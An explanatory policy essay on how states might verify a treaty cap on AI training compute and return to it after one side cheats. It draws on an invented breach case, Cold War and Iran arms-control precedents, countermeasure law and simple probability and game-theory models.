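# Returning to limits on AI compute after one side has broken them: verification and the order of steps

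## What a compute agreement limits and what a breach sets in motion

A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit how much processing work anyone may put into training an artificial intelligence system. "Compute" means that work and, by extension, the chips that supply it. No such agreement is in force. If states signed one and one side broke it, the other would probably suspend its own commitments in response. To return to the limits, both sides would then have to undo what they had done, in an agreed order, with each able to check the other.

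### Why the limits fall on compute

Developers build a large AI model out of algorithms, data and compute. Anyone who has the algorithms and data can copy them in minutes, so an inspector who finds no copy has learned very little. The chips that supply compute are harder to hide, because only a few firms can make advanced ones, and running thousands of them together takes a building, a grid connection and cooling. They are also expensive. Sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, cost around $500,000 in 2025, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. At that price, 150,000 of them would cost about $4.7 billion. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need up to 105 megawatts before any cooling. A state could hide a purchase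 like that, but it would have to conceal both the spending and the power use.

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. Each state hands over a register of chip locations, types, quantities and any serial numbers. To check the limits on research, inspectors might interview scientists and track where former AI researchers work and live. These research inspections would be hard for most governments to accept and would provide weaker evidence of compliance than the chip checks.

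Chips are also a better thing to count than electricity. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that the limited volume of advanced chips and memory is what holds Chinese developers back, and that spare power cannot make up for chips they do not have. Qian's paper, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, makes this argument in response to the common claim that China's huge power supply will win it the AI race.

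Compute is still only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what worries people. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. A developer can also "distil" a rival's model by training a cheaper one on its outputs. In a White House memo that the Los Angeles Times described in May 2026, US officials accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, at a fraction of the original cost, though they did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. A cap on compute would miss much of the capability gained in these ways. The MIRI draft deals with better algorithms by restricting research into efficiency and letting its agency change the thresholds over time, so the cap in such an agreement is unlikely to stay fixed for long.

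### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. People write these totals in powers of ten, where 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

AI chips differ in speed, so a count of chips needs a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, which the MIRI draft sets at a peak of 990 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. Real training runs fall well short of that peak, so the calculations here assume each H100-equivalent delivers 4e14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of it. The length of a run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the product of 4e14 and the number of H100-equivalents. A run of 1e26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents takes 29 days.

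### What an agreement would contain

Any workable agreement needs a cap, declarations of who holds which chips, a body to verify those declarations, and consequences for breaking the rules. The cap can limit the size of a training run, the number of chips a party may operate unmonitored, or both.

The MIRI draft does both and sets strict limits. It bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP. Developers must report runs between 1e22 and 1e24 in advance, and submit the training code, to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. Smaller runs are unrestricted. "Post-training", meaning further training of an existing model, has a lower ceiling of 1e23. That ceiling matters more than it once did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading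 US developers, rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. A cap that covered only a model's initial training would leave out that share.

Under the draft treaty, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty's start, and each state must update its register at least every 90 days. Sixteen chips running at 4e14 FLOP per second each would need about five years to reach 1e24 FLOP, so an owner who stays within the limit cannot do much harm alone. Scrapped chips count as working chips until the agency certifies their destruction. The agency's council can order an inspection of a suspect site by majority vote, and the host state then has 24 hours to give inspectors access. The draft sets out escalating responses to violations, from extra monitoring to military action. It states that it was not written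 by policymakers and that its thresholds are guesses.

According to a note to the draft, MIRI's technical governance team is also working on proposals for states that would rather begin with smaller steps. These would let AI research continue while keeping the option of a later halt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for another milder approach, "pacing", in which democracies slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian rivals. His proposal is not a treaty text, and somebody would have to measure that lead.

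### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up an emergency line. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed on any limit on compute.

American and Chinese officials first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times, and met again in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended the Swiss meeting said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

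In September, before a summit in Washington, US and Chinese officials proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government then announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel in its own words. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither side has made clear which incidents would warrant a call (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told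 the US broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then settle on a threshold for telling the other. A compute cap would also need a reporting requirement and a threshold, along with much else.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that it was their third meeting of the year and left their disputes over chips unresolved. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government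 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details or timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but the WGCU article does not mention a session.

Neither government shows much interest in slowing down. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to permit a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. The evidence about Beijing is more indirect. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told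 the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap", but this is an adversary's interpretation. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, were about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and included no commitment on speed.

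The most recent step was a domestic meeting on 3 December between US officials and six companies that had signed an AI accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no steps that would limit compute. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

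### An invented case

There is no real agreement to examine, so this example is invented. States A and B agree that neither will allow a training run above 1e26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Both declare their chips to a verification body, but B then cheats.

| State B's chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 1,300,000 |
| Declared | 1,100,000 |
| Scrapped | 50,000 |
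| Hidden | 150,000 |

B also trains a model with 5e26 FLOP, five times the cap. If B used only the hidden chips, the run took about 96 days, but those chips could have passed the cap in about 19 days. Those 19 days are B's breakout time, the time a party needs, after deciding to cheat, to complete a forbidden run.

The declared chips are dangerous too, because all 1,100,000 working on one run would reach 1e26 FLOP in under three days. Counting chips therefore enforces a cap on training only if somebody also monitors what the chips are doing. The hidden 150,000 are only about an eighth of the chips B still has, but they matter because nobody is monitoring them.

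When A finds out, it suspends its own cap, stops selling chips to B and cuts off B's access to cloud computing, which is computing power rented from a distant data centre. Similar restrictions already exist. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting its Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. It did so without a compute agreement in place, and A would likewise have had reasons to limit sales to B before B cheated.

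### Two sides with something to undo

After A's reply, neither state is keeping to the limits. B has to bring 150,000 chips under monitoring and deal with a model that it had promised not to train. A has to put its own training back under the cap and reopen the trade it closed. The two may not be equally at fault. International law allows an injured state to take a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act done temporarily in response to another state's breach, and A will say that its suspension was one. But A's laboratories may have used the suspension to start large training runs, and B will want those stopped whatever their legal status.

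Each side then has a reason to wait. If B gives up its hidden chips first, it loses its main leverage, and A may find a reason to keep the trade closed. If A resumes its cap and sends chips first, B may take them and keep a second site hidden.

The nearest precedent is the nuclear agreement that Iran concluded with six powers and the European Union in 2015. It limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, which began in January 2016. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Talks on a mutual return failed in 2021–22. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and United Nations sanctions returned through "snapback", a procedure that reimposes lifted penalties without a new agreement. In November 2026 Trump was still telling Xi that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon.

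The Iran agreement is the closest case because its limits applied to things that inspectors could count, both sides stopped meeting their obligations, and negotiators then spent years on who should undo what, and when. But only Iran accepted restrictions, in return for sanctions relief, so the United States could have returned by lifting sanctions, without opening any of its own facilities to inspectors. The compute cap binds both A and B, so A's return needs checking too, and A will have to accept inspections that the United States never faced under the Iran agreement. Also, the United States, which owed relief, withdrew from the Iran agreement first, whereas B cheated while A was still complying.

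For A and B, a return depends on four questions:

1. What happened? B's declaration falls 200,000 chips short of its purchases, and a quarter of that gap has an innocent explanation. B may also say that a company hid the rest without the government's knowledge.
2. What can the parties restore? B can hand over chips. It cannot make its engineers forget what they learned from the forbidden run, and nobody can easily prove that the last copy of a model is gone.
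3. Who moves first, and what does the other side owe in return for each step?
4. What prevents a repeat, now that A knows B was able to hide 150,000 chips and B knows how quickly A will close the trade?

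## Deciding whether there was a breach and how serious it was

An accusation usually starts with numbers that do not match, such as the number of chips B bought and the number it declared in the hypothetical case. Before A suspends anything, somebody has to find out what happened to the missing chips, whether B broke the agreement, and, if so, how serious the breach was.

### From alarm to finding

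Evidence of a possible breach can come from the verification body's own records or from a government's spies and satellites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses both. Its inspectors pick out suspect sites by combining tips from national intelligence agencies with their own, more limited information (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). For compute, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence points to a violation.

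The accused state should then get a short time to explain. If its explanation fails, inspectors have to visit, and treaties differ widely over who can send them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and the accused state cannot refuse it, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Inspections are harder to get under the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is not in force. The accuser must produce evidence, some of it perhaps sensitive, and persuade 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's council (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The START treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons left disputes to a two-country commission that decided by consensus. Under the Iran agreement, complaints went to a Joint Commission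 of its members, according to *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament* (2024).

With only two parties, a consensus rule would give B a veto over any finding against itself. A and B would do better to let either state demand an inspection without a vote, and to have the verification body's technical staff establish the facts. The governments would then decide only how serious the breach was. The IAEA divides the work similarly. Its inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 states decides whether to send the case to the UN Security Council.

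A timetable for A and B might look like this. The deadlines are invented, except for the 24-hour limit for access, which comes from the MIRI draft.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Technical staff, from their own records or a tip from A | Day 0 |
| Request for clarification | Technical staff; B must answer | Day 3 |
| Challenge inspection | Either state, without a vote; B cannot refuse | Inspectors on site by day 4 |
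| Finding of fact | Technical staff | Day 10 |
| Grading | The two governments, using thresholds they agreed beforehand | Day 12 |

B's hidden chips could pass the cap in 19 days, so this timetable works only if the alarm comes early. If it came on day 10 of the forbidden run, the inspectors would arrive on day 14 but would not report until day 20, a day too late, so they would need the power to have the chips switched off when they arrive. Daley warns that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

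The staff must also be free to report that they do not know. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, describes two suspected cases of Soviet biological weapons, the "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Both remained a mystery until relations improved and Moscow released more information.

### What a first alarm is worth

When a state complies in most years, even good monitoring can produce as many false alarms as true ones. Suppose B has a 5% chance of committing a violation in any year. The verification body detects 90% of violations, and in 5% of the years when B complies it raises an alarm by mistake. Over 1,000 such years B would cheat in 50, and the body would catch 45 of those violations. B would comply in the other 950, and the body would wrongly accuse it in 47.5 of them on average. Only 45 of the 92.5 alarms would be right, which is 49%:

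(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 ÷ 0.0925 ≈ 0.49

If A suspended its cap at the first alarm, about half the time it would be punishing a state that had complied, and A would be the one in breach. Even if B complied perfectly for ten years, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

If a second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, there is a violation about 94% of the time when both raise an alarm. But requiring both alarms means catching only 81% of violations. Independence is also hard to get. If a clerk failed to record 50,000 scrapped chips, a second look at the same records would repeat the mistake, whereas inspectors who visited the site and counted the chips would not. So a first alarm justifies questions and an inspection, and A can prepare its response in the meantime, but it should not suspend its own commitments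 until there is a finding.

The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how likely cheating was to begin with. After one proven breach, A might put the yearly chance of another at 30%. The same alarm would then be right about 89% of the time, and A could reasonably react faster.

These rates are assumptions, and nobody knows what they would be for compute. In nuclear arms control, Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system of each type, though weaker predecessors did fail. For example, the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

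### Five explanations for an alarm

Even when the facts are clear, the same alarm can have very different causes.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Is it a breach? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | Scrapping records, destroyed chips | Minor breach of the duty to declare | Corrected declaration |
| Disputed reading of the rule | B reported its actions openly, but counted them differently | Unclear until the parties settle the reading | Agreed interpretation |
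| Company acting alone | The company deceived B as well, and B stops it once told | Yes, if B had promised to prevent it | Access to the site, penalties for the company |
| Deliberate state programme | State money, disguise, false answers | Yes, the gravest kind | Surrender of the chips and much closer checks |
| Compliant run with a more capable result than intended | Logs show a total under the cap | No | A lower cap |

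Disputes over what an agreement means often begin with a gap the negotiators left. Suppose B trains a model with 9e25 FLOP, trains it further with 4e25, and reports two runs under the cap. A will add them and get 1.3e26, which is over the cap. American senators worried about a similar gap in 1988, when they debated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They asked whether the Soviet Union could test a new ballistic missile once beyond 5,500 kilometres to take it outside the treaty, then test it at the banned ranges. The chief US negotiator said that one long flight would take the missile outside the treaty. The State Department later narrowed his answer in a letter that did not indicate whether the Soviet Union agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with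 the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

B may blame a company. That would be plausible for 1,000 chips but much less so for 150,000, given the money and electricity they need. B's behaviour after the alarm is better evidence than its denial, because a government that was deceived has good reason to open the site and stop the run.

A compliant run that produces an unexpectedly capable model is the easiest case to mistake for cheating. If training became five times more efficient, a legal run of 1e26 FLOP would match what B's forbidden run of 5e26 achieves today. Daley points out that models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more compute to answer a question. In either case, A would have reason for alarm, but B would have kept its promise. Baker suggests updating the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and A should ask for that instead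 of alleging a breach.

### Grading the breach

A finding needs one grade for how certain it is and another for how serious the breach is. Governments have often run the two together. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) reported that in January 1984 the White House accused the Soviet Union of violating five provisions of arms agreements and of "almost certainly" or "probably" violating four more. Those qualifiers describe certainty. The current American terms cover some of both, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020). A "compliance concern" is a case in which the facts or the law are still unsettled, and a "violation" is conduct that Washington has found inconsistent with an obligation. Washington called Russia's INF violation a "material breach" because the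 broken obligations were essential to the treaty's purpose.

Breakout time, the time hidden chips would need to reach the cap of 1e26 FLOP, is a natural measure of how serious it is to hide them. It is nearly eight years for 1,000 H100-equivalents, 289 days for 10,000, and 19 days for B's 150,000. A and B could agree in advance that hiding enough chips to pass the cap within 90 days, about 32,000, is a material breach. B's breach would be material by that standard, and also because B completed a run five times over the cap.

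### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1990

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help direct interceptors across the whole territory. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The radar had already been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The United States first called it "almost certainly" a violation, in 1984, and then a definite one in February 1985, according to the 1985 press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

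The Soviet government publicly claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The government continued its public denials for almost three more years.

During those years the Soviet Union tried several ways to resolve the dispute without confessing. It let Americans tour the site in 1987. The Los Angeles Times's *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described the tour as a possible way of acknowledging a mistake without saying so. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar verifiably if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). That October it proposed turning the station into a space research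 centre. Washington refused these compromises and demanded complete destruction. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* complained that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give.

Washington also tied progress in other arms talks to the radar, according to a commentary in Asia Times. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised President Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation in October. Demolition began only in May 1990, to help clear the way for a treaty on strategic weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). That was almost seven years after the satellite found the radar.

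### The 9M729 missile, 2008–2019

The INF dispute was harder because no single test proved the violation. The treaty let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land at any range if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* set out the American account in November 2018. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

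Russia began testing the missile in 2008, but the United States did not raise the tests with Russia until May 2013 or publish a finding until July 2014. Some members of Congress suspected that the Obama administration had delayed to protect another arms treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, testified that the government had not known until later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Her explanation fits the way Russia ran the tests. Inspections under the treaty could not help because they had ended in 2001.

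American officials gave Moscow a good deal of evidence in private. According to the Congressional Research Service, it included the following:

- Russia's internal name for the vehicle that carried the launcher
- the names of the companies that developed and built the system
- the history and coordinates of the tests

The United States did not make the missile's name public until late 2017, and did not publicly explain the paired tests until a year later. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that it waited in order to protect its sources. To show that both launchers had fired the same missile, the United States presumably needed advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. If Russia learned exactly what the Americans had intercepted, it could hide the next test better. Coats said that for five years Russian officials had denied the charge and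 asked for more information in order to learn how the United States had detected the missile.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name, and then claimed that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. America's NATO allies still called a violation only "the most plausible assessment" in October 2018, and did not fully endorse the American finding until that December. The Dutch government had by then confirmed the missile independently, and Der Spiegel reported that US officials had shared satellite imagery of a flight with allies, according to *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase* on Johnson's Russia List. Coats's public statement explained the paired tests without describing how the United States had observed them, so Washington could perhaps have published something similar years earlier.

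In January 2019, in the last attempt at a settlement, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. American officials refused, because looking at a missile does not reveal how far it can fly. They insisted that Russia destroy every 9M729, along with its launchers and support equipment. Both sides announced in February that they were suspending the treaty, and it ended on 2 August.

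### Why only one breach was cured

The radar was a fixed building that anyone with a satellite could check, and it was unfinished, so the Soviet Union gave up something it had never used. By late 2018, Russia had several battalions of working missiles that it could move and hide. Gorbachev wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, which was an obstacle to American space-based defences, and to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons, whereas Coats judged that Russia probably wanted to be free of the INF Treaty. President Trump also had a reason to leave, since China had never joined and was building the kinds of missiles that the United States had given up.

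Persistence worked at Krasnoyarsk because Moscow wanted further agreements that Washington could withhold. Washington also pressed Russia over the missile, but Russia did not return to compliance. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States raised the missile in more than 30 senior-level meetings with Russia before February 2019, restricted trade with two Russian firms and funded research into an American equivalent.

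B's hidden chips partly resemble both. They sit in a large building, but they work, B has already used them, and B can move them. Unlike the United States in 2019, A can pass a secret tip about the site to the verification body, whose inspectors can count the chips and publish what they find without exposing A's source. This could also help A win outside support, since many states are unhappy to rely on intelligence from the few countries that can afford to gather it, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI has noted.

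### How much verification is adequate

Both disputes involved the question of how much doubt a government should accept, which instruments cannot answer. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than seismology. The talks failed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

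Daley draws on *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks. On this view, technical evidence narrows the range of sensible answers, but politicians choose within that range, and some exploit real uncertainty to block a deal. One example was the claim that a cheat could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy to achieve, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. A separate paper with the same title, *The politics of verification* (1993), goes further, arguing that adequate verification was feasible and blaming the slow progress on several US administrations' unwillingness to face the real question.

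The false-alarm arithmetic supports Gallagher and Daley. Suppose the verification body could cut its false alarms from 5% of compliant years to 1%, but would then detect only 70% of violations. About 79% of its alarms would be correct, up from 49%, but it would miss 15 of 50 violations instead of five. An engineer can calculate these rates, but A's choice between the two options depends on whether it fears a hidden model more than a needless rupture.

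Even if adequacy is political, Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on thresholds for what counts as a significant breach and on what follows from one. This is best done early, because neither side yet knows which of them will be accused, so neither can shape the rule to suit its case. With 19 days of breakout time, they would also have no time to negotiate a rule afterwards.

An agreed threshold can settle how serious a proven breach is, but it cannot prove one, so the inspection rights matter more. In the precedents, both treaties already had clear limits, on where a radar could stand and how far a missile could fly, and Moscow accepted those limits but denied the facts. A cheat can also use a published threshold to decide how much to hide. B could hide 31,000 chips and stay just under the threshold for a material breach, so smaller quantities need consequences too, and the parties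 need a date for reviewing every number.

Daley proposes that both sides test the monitoring methods together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat, and publish the remaining uncertainty. Scientists did this for the test ban, but it took them two decades. A and B would need much shorter cycles. A government could still reject the results, but it would have to argue against tests that its own experts had helped to run.

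## Choosing a response that can later be withdrawn

Once inspectors have confirmed that B hid 150,000 chips and trained a model five times over the cap, A has to get those chips under control and penalize B for the breach. A also has to keep a return to the limits possible, because B has less to gain from undoing its breach if A does something it cannot undo.

### The options open to A

The ratings in this table are judgements, made for B's case.

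| Response | Speed | Harm | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | Days, if B admits the inspectors | Low | Easy |
| Withholding A's own chip data | Immediate | Low, but B can check less | Easy, though B will want the missing records |
| Cutting cloud access | Hours | Moderate; B's hospitals and universities lose computing too | Easy, unless customers have moved elsewhere |
| Stopping chip sales | Months, because B keeps the chips it has | Moderate at first, then growing | Partial; B may have built up its own suppliers |
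| Suspending A's cap | Immediate on paper, weeks for a first oversized model | High, including for other states | Easy on paper, but A cannot untrain a model |
| Withdrawal | Months of notice | High; inspections end | Hard; it takes a new agreement |
| Force | Hours | Very high | None |

Most of these responses would punish B without stopping it. B's forbidden run took 96 days on chips it already had, so a sales ban announced on the first day would not have slowed the run. Only force, or inspectors with the power to switch off the chips, would have ended it.

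Suspending the cap is harder to reverse than it looks, because A would keep any model it trained during the suspension, even if it reimposed the cap immediately afterward. If A put a million H100-equivalents on one run, it would match B's 5e26 FLOP in about two weeks.

### What international law allows

A could suspend the agreement itself. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end it or suspend it, in whole or in part. B's run clearly qualifies, since the cap is essential to the agreement's purpose. The convention normally requires three months' notice, so A would need to use the exception for special urgency. During a suspension, both states must avoid acts that would obstruct a return to the agreement, which would arguably include a rush of oversized training runs by A's laboratories.

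A could instead leave the agreement in force and take countermeasures. The rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts rely on them widely. Articles 49 to 53 set these conditions:

- A may act only to induce B to comply, and only by leaving its own obligations to B unperformed for the time being.
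- As far as possible, A must choose measures that let it resume those obligations later.
- A may not use force or infringe fundamental human rights.
- The measures must be commensurate with the injury.
- A must first call on B to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before giving notice.
- A must stop as soon as B has met its obligations.

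If A overreacts, it can become liable itself, according to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*. A countermeasure is more likely to be considered proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one, according to the commission's commentary as reproduced by ILSA, an association of law students. That favours suspending A's cap over seizing B's bank deposits, for example. But the cap also protects other countries. If they belong to the agreement, A owes it to them too, and countermeasures excuse A only towards B. Stopping chip sales to B may need no excuse, because it is unfriendly but lawful unless A had promised to sell B chips.

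The duty to stop applies only once B has both ended the breach and repaired the injury. Repair means restoring the earlier situation where possible, paying for any measurable damage that remains, and giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or apology. Since B's engineers cannot forget what they learned, A could claim for years that B still owed it something. The two states should therefore agree in writing what will count as full repair. The articles forbid any form of satisfaction that humiliates the state giving it. Soviet officials spent years avoiding a confession over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and B may be just as reluctant to admit its breach.

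### The American countermeasures of 2023

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, complaining that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Russia then called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach on both points, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

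Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. His foreign ministry gave two grounds, a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances since 2010, but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It could have suspended the treaty too, but chose four countermeasures instead, described in the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

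| From | What the United States withheld | What Russia had done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces | Withheld its own data |
| 1 June | Notices about the location and status of missiles and launchers | Stopped sending notices in February |
| 1 June | Inspections on US territory, by revoking inspectors' visas | Refused American inspections since August 2022 |
| 1 June | Telemetry from missile launches | Refused to meet to agree which launches to cover |

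Each measure matched something Russia had stopped doing. The United States told Russia about the measures in advance and offered to reverse them all if Russia complied. The United States kept to the warhead limits and continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under older agreements. In May it published the totals from the data it was withholding.

The United States could have reversed these steps quickly, but it never had reason to. A State Department official said in early June that Moscow had "refused to change their current course", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Inspections never resumed. Russia had already decided to do without the exchange of information, so losing the American half did it little harm, and its main dispute was over Ukraine. Neither government announced that it would exceed the limits, but Russia had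 promised to stay within them before the countermeasures began, so the countermeasures contributed little to that result.

New START then expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its limits informally for another year, and that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to join, according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). After the treaty expired, Russia said it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). The Kremlin was still calling for them on 20 October,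 according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

The United States and Russia were in dispute for the last three years of their treaty, which then expired, leaving them no agreement to return to. A and B could avoid this by agreeing that time under suspension does not count towards the agreement's term.

### How long a suspension should last

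A simple game illustrates the answer. In each round, states A and B each either keep to the limits or break them. If both keep to them, each gets 3 points. If both break them, each gets 1. If only one breaks them, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, a ratio that economists call the discount factor.

By cheating for one round B gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Suppose A then suspends its own limits for a fixed number of rounds, in which both states get 1, after which both return. Each round of suspension costs B 2 points, discounted for the delay:

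- One round: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- Two rounds: 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42

Suspending for one round does not deter B, because B gains 2 points by breaking the limits and loses only 1.8 from the suspension, but suspending for two rounds does. If monitoring were perfect, A could threaten to suspend forever, in which case B would lose 18 points, and A would never have to carry out the threat.

False alarms change this. Suppose A suspends at every alarm, and 5% of the rounds in which B complies still produce one. Let V be the value of the agreement to each state, counting all future rounds, and P its value at the start of a suspension. For a two-round suspension:

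V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05P), where P = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81V

This gives a V of about 28.4. Without false alarms V would be 30, and with no agreement at all it would be 10.

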